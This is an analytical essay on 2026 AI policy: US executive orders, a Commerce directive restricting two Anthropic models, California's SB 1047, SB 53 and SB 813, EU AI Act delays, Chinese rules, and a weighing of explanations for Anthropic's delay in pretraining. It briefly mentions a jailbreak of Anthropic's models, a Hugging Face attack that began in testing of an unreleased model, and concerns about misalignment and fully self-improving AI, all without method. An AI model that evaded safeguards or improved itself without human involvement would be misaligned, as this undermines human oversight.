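|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump called off the signing of an order on reviewing models up to 90 days before release | No |
| 2 June | He signed an order with reviews of up to 30 days | No |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Yes |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the restriction | |
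| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord | No |
| 4 October | Trump appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" | No |
| 3 November | Democrats won both houses of Congress | |

Descriptions of a decision can differ because they compare it with different rejected alternatives. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the June order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach, while Insurance Journal's headline called the order itself hands-off. The first description compares the order with having no order, and the second fits a comparison with compulsory testing. The order expressly stated that it was not meant to create a licensing system.

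In September, when researchers and executives called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed their warnings as the work of extremely negative forces and said that whoever wins in AI wins, according to 444's Hungarian news article *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026). The AI Responsibility Accord followed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page in which the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. 444 adds that the companies can essentially choose their own auditors. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

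Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had already rejected a pause because other countries were continuing to develop AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says Trump also named the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and a Pentagon research official. None of them came from Commerce, which had the most experience testing models. The group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, a deadline of around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the group would also consider how companies report incidents, using powers the government already had.

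Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have stopped states from adding certain duties for AI developers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to let stricter state laws survive, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

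The election changed who could propose a law more than who could block one. The new Congress could pass such a bill in 2027, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so an override would also need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

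### The June order to Anthropic

The strictest federal act of the year was also one of the least public. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own employees, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

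The government did not publish the directive at the time, but we can be confident about what it did because the evidence does not come from Anthropic alone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog quotes the letter's licence requirement for the two models. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe a later letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks.

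The government's reasons are less certain. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details, and that the government appeared to be concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the jailbreak may not explain why Commerce acted against Anthropic and not its rivals. Another possible reason is hostility. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, who supported the directive and mocked "pre-IPO valuation", an apparent reference to Anthropic's planned share listing.

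Hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, though, because later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hostility might still explain why the government gave Anthropic a legal order rather than a request.

### Testing four explanations

Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for calling off the signing in May. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". Clayton's view that "the risk of not being first is high" is similar, and rivalry is a plausible reason for rejecting a slowdown. But it can't explain why Trump refused one order on 21 May and signed another on 2 June, because the American lead is unlikely to have changed much in 12 days. People have also used rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Supporters of the May draft argued that without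 oversight, hostile states could turn the most powerful models against the US. RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls* reports that when Commerce restricted Anthropic, some executives and investors complained that this was giving Chinese developers time to catch up.

Company lobbying explains the events of May much better. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks contacted the president in the hours before the ceremony. They argued that companies would treat a voluntary review as compulsory, and that it could slow development. Trump then told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". The timing and Trump's argument both fit the lobbying explanation, as does the shorter review period in the next version of the order.

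This evidence has limits. It comes largely from unnamed officials, some of whom were angry with Sacks for changing his mind and may have wanted to blame him. The order had also become weaker before anyone called. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have required companies to share their models. The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* counts the 30 days back from a model's release to other trusted partners, and that release could come before the public one.

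AI companies also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lobbyist broadly supported the May draft, while other companies wanted a 14-day review. Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models, but did not get one. Companies were most successful when they asked Trump not to do something he already had doubts about, and had much less success in legislatures. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Passing that ban required majorities in both houses, whereas lobbyists could stop an order by persuading Trump not to sign it.

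*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump and then drafted it. If the reports are true, a company acted to shape the policy, which is one sign of capture. Capture also requires that the policy moved away from the public interest, and without the accord Trump might have done nothing. To show capture, an analyst would need evidence that officials had been preparing something stricter and dropped it.

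Public alarm may explain why Trump acted at all in September. The accord came five weeks before an election in which more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. But the question covered both together, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about safety. Alarm does not explain the accord's content well. Crowell & Moring point out that the White House moved towards self-policing while concern was rising. The June order cannot have been a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, which happened in July, though officials were already worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

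Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. This suggests that at least part of the bill was written with other dangers in mind, and that the attack mainly gave Lieu and Moran a good moment to introduce it.

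The last explanation is that Trump did not want binding rules. In July 2025, long before any of these decisions, he compared AI to a baby that must be allowed to grow, so the evidence for his view doesn't come from the decisions it is meant to explain. His view helps explain why both the June order and the accord were voluntary. But he was apparently ready to sign the May draft until the day of the ceremony, so his views alone did not rule out a longer review. The June directive fits his views worst. Either he approved it and was less opposed to intervention than his speeches suggest, or Commerce acted without him and his views did not settle federal policy. RecentlyHeard reports that even industry leaders were unsure who was making the decisions.

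Trump's views best explain the preference for voluntary measures, lobbying best explains the cancelled ceremony, and alarm best explains the timing of the accord. Dated drafts of the May order would show how much of the change came after the phone calls.

### California's three bills

California provides a better comparison, because the governor and the party in control of the legislature stayed the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

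| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covered | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
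| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation that causes harm, and 30% after that | $1 million per violation |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection probably did not decide the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only developers of very large models. The bills differed most in the burden they put on companies. SB 1047 could have made developers liable for failing to prevent a disaster, whereas SB 53 required frameworks of a kind that most of the largest developers already published. Newsom may still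 have been sincere, because a size limit that seems too crude for strict duties can be acceptable for a reporting rule.

The large AI companies' positions also changed between the two bills. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed SB 1047. After amendments that Anthropic had asked for, the company said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, and the other large companies opposed it less strongly than they had SB 1047. Their softer opposition may have been a result of the weaker bill rather than a separate cause of the different outcome.

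The evidence available to Newsom had also changed. After the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which appear in SB 53. The experts may have persuaded him, or he may have chosen a process likely to recommend something he could sign. His letters to the group before it started work would help to distinguish these explanations.

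SB 813, which he signed in 2026, concerns outside checks on AI systems. In the version Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That version offered companies a benefit, whereas SB 1047 had mainly threatened them with penalties. If the final law kept the defence, a bargain with industry is a good explanation of why the bill passed. If legislators removed it, public alarm becomes a more plausible explanation. Any vote before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, can't have been a response to that disclosure.

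California's politicians made their choice during a federal dispute over state AI laws. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote left states free to pass such laws, and the White House has since tried to limit those laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

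### Why the EU delayed one set of duties and not another

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and separate duties for general-purpose models. The EU postponed the duties for hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

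EU procedure may explain why the EU postponed the high-risk duties while the enforcement powers for the most capable models began on schedule. The 2024 law had already set the start date for those powers, so nobody had to decide anything in 2026. Postponing the high-risk duties required the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states to agree on a new law. This is a simpler explanation than the one an analyst who treats the EU as one actor might give, that it had become less worried about everyday uses of AI and more worried about the most capable models.

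They agreed to postpone only the duties for high-risk systems. Lobbying alone can't explain that choice, because in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both those duties and the ones for general-purpose models. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas it already had a code of practice for general-purpose models. That reason fits the difference well, but so does an explanation based on interests, because the high-risk duties affect thousands of European businesses, while most of the leading general-purpose developers are American.

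Interests do seem to have mattered earlier. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France first proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, then opposed regulating them about 18 months later. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs could "kill Mistral". The Trump administration later lobbied against the act, but Kraus notes that France changed its position before Trump's second term, so this lobbying can't have caused the change.

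### What outsiders know about China

There is much less evidence about the Chinese government's decisions. The leadership does not publish minutes of its discussions, newspapers can't report freely on disputes between ministries, and no opposition party can summon officials to testify. Outsiders mostly have official rules, drafts and speeches, which are weak evidence of motives.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are an unusually well-documented case. The internet regulator published a draft in April that made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version in July required them only to take effective measures to improve that data, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public in China. The regulator issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the ministries for science and industry,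 joined it in issuing the final rules.

The rules became softer as agencies responsible for growth became involved, which we would expect from bureaucratic politics. But the regulator had also invited public comments, and companies and scholars had criticised the draft, so the changes may have been a response to them. Senior leaders may equally have ordered the changes. The published texts can't show which explanation is right.

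Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of energy projects, *Policy Making in China* (1988), found that Chinese agencies bargained extensively with each other. Lieberthal and Oksenberg could interview officials, which is much harder today, and Xi Jinping has since concentrated power at the top. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should become self-reliant in AI and build systems to warn of its risks. The speech shows that both are official aims, but not which would take priority if they conflicted.

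### When to treat a state as one actor

As with companies, treating a state as one actor is still useful for broad questions and for decisions that one person can make alone. Many officials' shared fear of falling behind is a good place to begin explaining why neither Washington nor Beijing had halted frontier AI by the end of 2026, and it doesn't require tracing each agency's part. Trump could decide alone on 21 May, but to explain his choice we still need to know who spoke to him last.

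For China, the available evidence often supports only an account that treats the government as a single actor. An analyst who writes that "Beijing decided" should treat the phrase as a placeholder to replace if better evidence appears, not as a finding that China's agencies agreed.

The approach is least reliable when a state's acts seem to contradict each other within days. On 2 June, Trump signed an order disclaiming any plan to require licences for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of them. Lawyers can reconcile the two acts, since controlling foreign access differs from controlling a release. But a foreign government that read them as steps in a single American plan could easily have mistaken the different concerns of two agencies for a strategy.

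## Choosing between explanations of one company's reversal

Companies can also seem to contradict themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models. The revision narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a dangerous model. On 30 November, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model for safety reasons.

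Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quotes the February policy, in which Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced the November delay alongside proposals for a federal law. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key paragraph, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model", moving the start from November to January, a wait of at least six weeks. He says this was "primarily in order to give us time to improve" the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), though "primarily" allows for other reasons.

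Much of Anthropic's activity continued during the delay. Customers could still use its existing models, as Rojas reported, and the paragraph does not mention further training of models that the company had already pretrained. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

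The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to. In February Anthropic limited its promise to delay, but it remained free to delay even without a lead. In April, between the two decisions, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals. The question is therefore why Anthropic chose a January start over a November one soon after giving itself more freedom not to wait.

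### Dating the decisions

Anthropic says its revised policy took effect on 24 February. Managers must have settled the wording before then, but nothing public shows when.

The delay probably began before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, is dated 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. The delay lasted more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

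Freedom Bunker treats this as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. That is probably right, since the stage of training, the approximate length and the concern about theft all match. But NDTV describes a pause of more than a month, which may already have happened by 26 October, before pretraining of the model in Amodei's essay was due to start. In that case, Anthropic would have postponed pretraining twice. An analyst should treat 26 October as the latest date for the decision, and check which conclusions would no longer hold if there were two delays.

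### Hoop tests, smoking guns and odds

Process tracing means testing an explanation of one case against evidence of the steps that led to the outcome. If staff pressure caused the delay, three steps must have occurred, each of which could have left a record: employees wanted a slower pace, managers knew this and worried about it, and someone then changed the schedule.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two useful tests in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing proves little because rival explanations may pass too. Finding a smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation, but not finding one weakens it only slightly, because people seldom write such things down.

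We can express both tests as changes in the odds. An analyst updates the odds between two explanations by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose two explanations start at even odds, and the analyst finds a document that is three times as likely to exist if the first is true. The odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the first is right.

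The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Odds if found | Odds if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: managers discussed the supposed cause before deciding | 95% | 50% | Multiply by 1.9 | Divide by 10 |
| Smoking gun: a memo gives it as the reason | 20% | 1% | Multiply by 20 | Multiply by 0.81 |

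Multiplying the odds for each piece of evidence works only if each piece adds something new. ABC News, Rojas, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* all took the company's reasons from Amodei's essay, so they count as one source for those reasons. An analyst who multiplied the odds by three for each of the four stories would get 81 to 1, when the essay justifies only 3 to 1.

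Several causes can also act together, but odds compare explanations that exclude each other. It helps to define each explanation as a claim that Anthropic would have started in November without that cause.

| Explanation | Hoop test | Smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the share listing | Anthropic had the money, or expected it, when it decided | A budget in which it can afford to wait only with the proceeds |
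| Greater perceived danger | Leaders thought the danger had grown before they decided | An internal risk assessment that recommends waiting |
| Assurance from rivals | Rivals had promised to slow down or begun to | A message that makes the delay conditional on a rival's slowdown |
| Pressure from staff | Employees wanted a slower pace and managers knew it | Managers' notes that predict resignations |
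| Reputation or influence over laws | Anthropic expected outsiders to hear of the delay | A lobbying plan that proposes it |
| Scheduling or computing limits | Something other than safety stood in the way of a November start | An earlier training plan with a January start |

None of the six smoking guns is public, so we have to rely on hoop tests and weaker evidence.

### Money from the listing

Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November, 24 days after it filed the prospectus. If the prospectus describes the same delay, the company decided on it before it had the money. It could have been counting on the proceeds, because it had been preparing to list since June. But it hardly needed the proceeds to afford a six-week delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company already had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow for the first half of the year.

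Anthropic could have paid for this delay with or without the proceeds of its listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but Mowshowitz attributes the loss to accounting, because the company had to revalue notes it had issued to investors as its stock rose in value. The proceeds may still affect how many models Anthropic can train over several years. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts its long-term commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more.

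The listing also gave new shareholders little power to stop a delay. According to the prospectus, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors.

### Greater perceived danger

This explanation passes its hoop test easily. In September, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough and companies had to slow down. He dated the acceleration in AI to roughly that summer, so his account also explains what had changed since February. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". This warning adds less support because it comes from the prospectus's list of risks.

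METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress came out in November, apparently too late to have caused the delay. But METR drew on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, so the company's managers could have noticed the acceleration earlier.

The role of the summer's incidents is less clear. In September Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, yet in November he wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Perhaps he only meant to reassure customers and investors that Anthropic was not hiding a breach. If he meant it literally, faster AI-driven research is the better explanation.

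There is also some evidence of what the company did with the time. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with over 100 more to follow. Rojas reports that these employees came from the teams that make models more capable. The figures are the company's own, and the count of problems doesn't show how many were serious.

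The explanation is weakest on which danger prompted the delay. According to NDTV, the prospectus gave theft as the reason, and Amodei added alignment five weeks later. A company that cared only about profit would also protect its most valuable property from theft. Anthropic may have left alignment out of the prospectus to avoid alarming investors, and Mowshowitz thinks the document as a whole plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Or alignment may have become a reason later, once the company was presenting the delay as part of a campaign. Drafts of the prospectus could help show which explanation is right.

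Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. In the November essay, Amodei called full self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous for any company to attempt. A company can pursue partial automation and oppose full automation without contradicting itself, but a company with the plan Mowshowitz describes is unlikely to accept a long delay.

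Anthropic's record offers modest support. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In the November essay, he claimed that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no real choice. A list of occasions when Anthropic considered waiting but went ahead would be more informative than either claim.

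### Rivals' pledges and staff pressure

The September pledges were mostly about outside evaluators, and no rival had publicly promised to match a delay in pretraining. But by 26 October, OpenAI had halted some training and shelved a model. RogerDearnaley, who defended Anthropic in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that safety problems had delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. Anthropic would therefore have lost less ground to OpenAI by waiting, even if the two companies had no understanding.

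Yeni Şafak quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that did not accept similar limits. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic did not expect its rivals to follow, because lawyers would probably have included the sentence anyway. Altman and Brockman's essay calling for limits on superintelligence could not have caused the delay, because they published it later on 30 November, as Lotz reports. Messages between the companies could show whether Anthropic had private assurances.

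The staff-pressure explanation also passes its hoop test. At the end of August, Anthropic pointed out that many of its employees had signed the letter on pacing, and promised to say more about how it would contribute, according to Fortune (2026). But Amodei and other founders had also signed the letter, so staff may not have needed to press them.

Employees may still have influenced the company without making threats. Amodei wrote in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He evidently thinks caution helps him hire. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say this to fit in, which would make safety look more important to recruitment than it is. Either way, the company could reasonably expect a delay to help it attract staff, though there is no sign that this was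 the deciding factor.

### Reputation and legislation

Amodei gives some direct evidence for this explanation. He introduced Anthropic's voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning his five proposed principles for AI legislation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end around when the new Congress was seated.

However, if Anthropic delayed the model to impress legislators, it disclosed the delay in an odd way. It first did so in the risk section of the prospectus, which Boston 25 News says runs to 93 pages. It also filed before the November election, when nobody knew which party would control Congress. A wish to influence legislation therefore explains the essay much better than it explains the delay.

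Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect a commercial motive behind the proposals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulating frontier companies would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out. The objection to the proposed law is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic imposed a delay on itself before the law existed.

The essay is also relevant to Burry's charge that the call for a slowdown is self-serving. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants regulators to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a ceiling would let companies that are behind catch up, which counts against the charge. But Amodei gave no figures for the thresholds, and Anthropic could still lobby for ones that suit it.

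### Scheduling and computing power

When training schedules slip, executives prefer to give a flattering reason. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker said the company had missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Neither offered evidence of the original schedule.

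According to Hindustan Times's report on the prospectus, Anthropic expected to receive the last of the computing capacity it was renting from SpaceX in December 2026, bringing the total rent to about $3.1 billion a month. A training run that began in January could use all of that capacity. Six weeks of it would cost about $4.3 billion, so Anthropic is unlikely to have left the chips idle. If it used them for work it had planned all along, it gave up little by waiting.

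Defenders answered that Anthropic would not risk a false claim. One commenter expected an employee to expose it, and another thought the company would lose trust for very little gain. These arguments count against an outright lie, but they are weaker if the delay had two real causes and Amodei mentioned only one, because an employee would then have no lie to expose.

As a stock-market filing, the prospectus is better evidence against this explanation. Here is how an analyst might weigh the safety explanation against scheduling, with illustrative ratios:

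| Evidence | How many times likelier if safety was the cause | Odds of safety to scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 |
| The prospectus blames security | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Anthropic moves staff from building models to safety | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| The last rented chips arrive just before the new start date | ½ | 3 to 1 |

The result depends heavily on the prospectus. If Anthropic's lawyers would have approved the same sentence for a delay that also had ordinary causes, the first ratio is 1 and the final odds are even.

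### Does Anthropic slow down only when it is ahead?

The February policy suggests a cynical prediction, that Anthropic will wait only when it can't lose first place by waiting. Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November looks like a good test. Freedom Bunker reports Google's claim that Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. If Anthropic delayed its own model while Google was overtaking it, the prediction would seem wrong.

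But Anthropic had probably made its decision at least 23 days earlier, so we can't tell from the release whether the company thought it was ahead at the time. We can test whether it changed its mind after the release, and it did not. Twelve days later, Amodei confirmed the delay and said it might get longer.

This is only weak evidence against the prediction. Google's claim concerned one index. The policy depends on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and that belief may rest on models that outsiders have never seen. Restarting a large training run within 12 days might also have been impractical.

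Other evidence suggests that Anthropic's lead was small even when it decided. Mowshowitz wrote in October that its models had recently compared poorly with its rivals', and Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had fallen from 145% to 45%. More than 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so falling behind with new ones would be expensive. Amodei thinks US companies usually have a lead of a few months at most. If a lead of that size counts as significant, the February condition is easy to meet. If it doesn't, Anthropic delayed when its policy did not require it to.

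January will be a better test. If a rival is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic's security work is unfinished, extending the delay would be strong evidence against the cynical prediction, and starting anyway would support it.

### A provisional ranking

1. Greater perceived danger, with theft better documented than misalignment.
2. Scheduling or computing limits, which may at least have made the delay cheap.
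3. Reputation and influence over laws, mainly as a reason for the announcement.
4. Pressure from staff, who seem to have wanted what their leaders wanted.
5. Assurance from rivals, because OpenAI's slowdown helped but nobody had promised to match the delay.
6. Money from the listing.

As a rough judgement, there is a 60% chance that Anthropic would have started in November if it had not been worried about security or alignment, and a 25% chance that ordinary constraints would have held it up regardless. The other four explanations share the remaining 15%, and the order of the third, fourth and fifth is close to a guess. The listing's last place is the most certain part of the ranking, because Anthropic had enough cash even if it decided after 19 November. The first place is less certain, because if there were two delays, the prospectus does not directly show why Anthropic made the second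 one, and the case for safety over scheduling loses its best evidence.

These documents could change the order:

- Training plans from August and September. A January start date in either would put scheduling first.
- Computing records for November and December. If the chips reserved for pretraining went to unplanned safety work, the delay was costly, and scheduling becomes much less likely.
- The risk assessment for the next model. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now requires one before it trains a more powerful model. An assessment from before 26 October that recommended waiting would strengthen the first explanation, and its contents would show whether the company feared theft, misalignment or both.
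- Successive drafts of the prospectus, which would show when the delay first appeared and whether anyone removed a reference to alignment.
- Messages between the policy team and the managers who set the training schedule. A proposal to delay the model for its effect on Congress, sent before the decision, would move reputation to the top.
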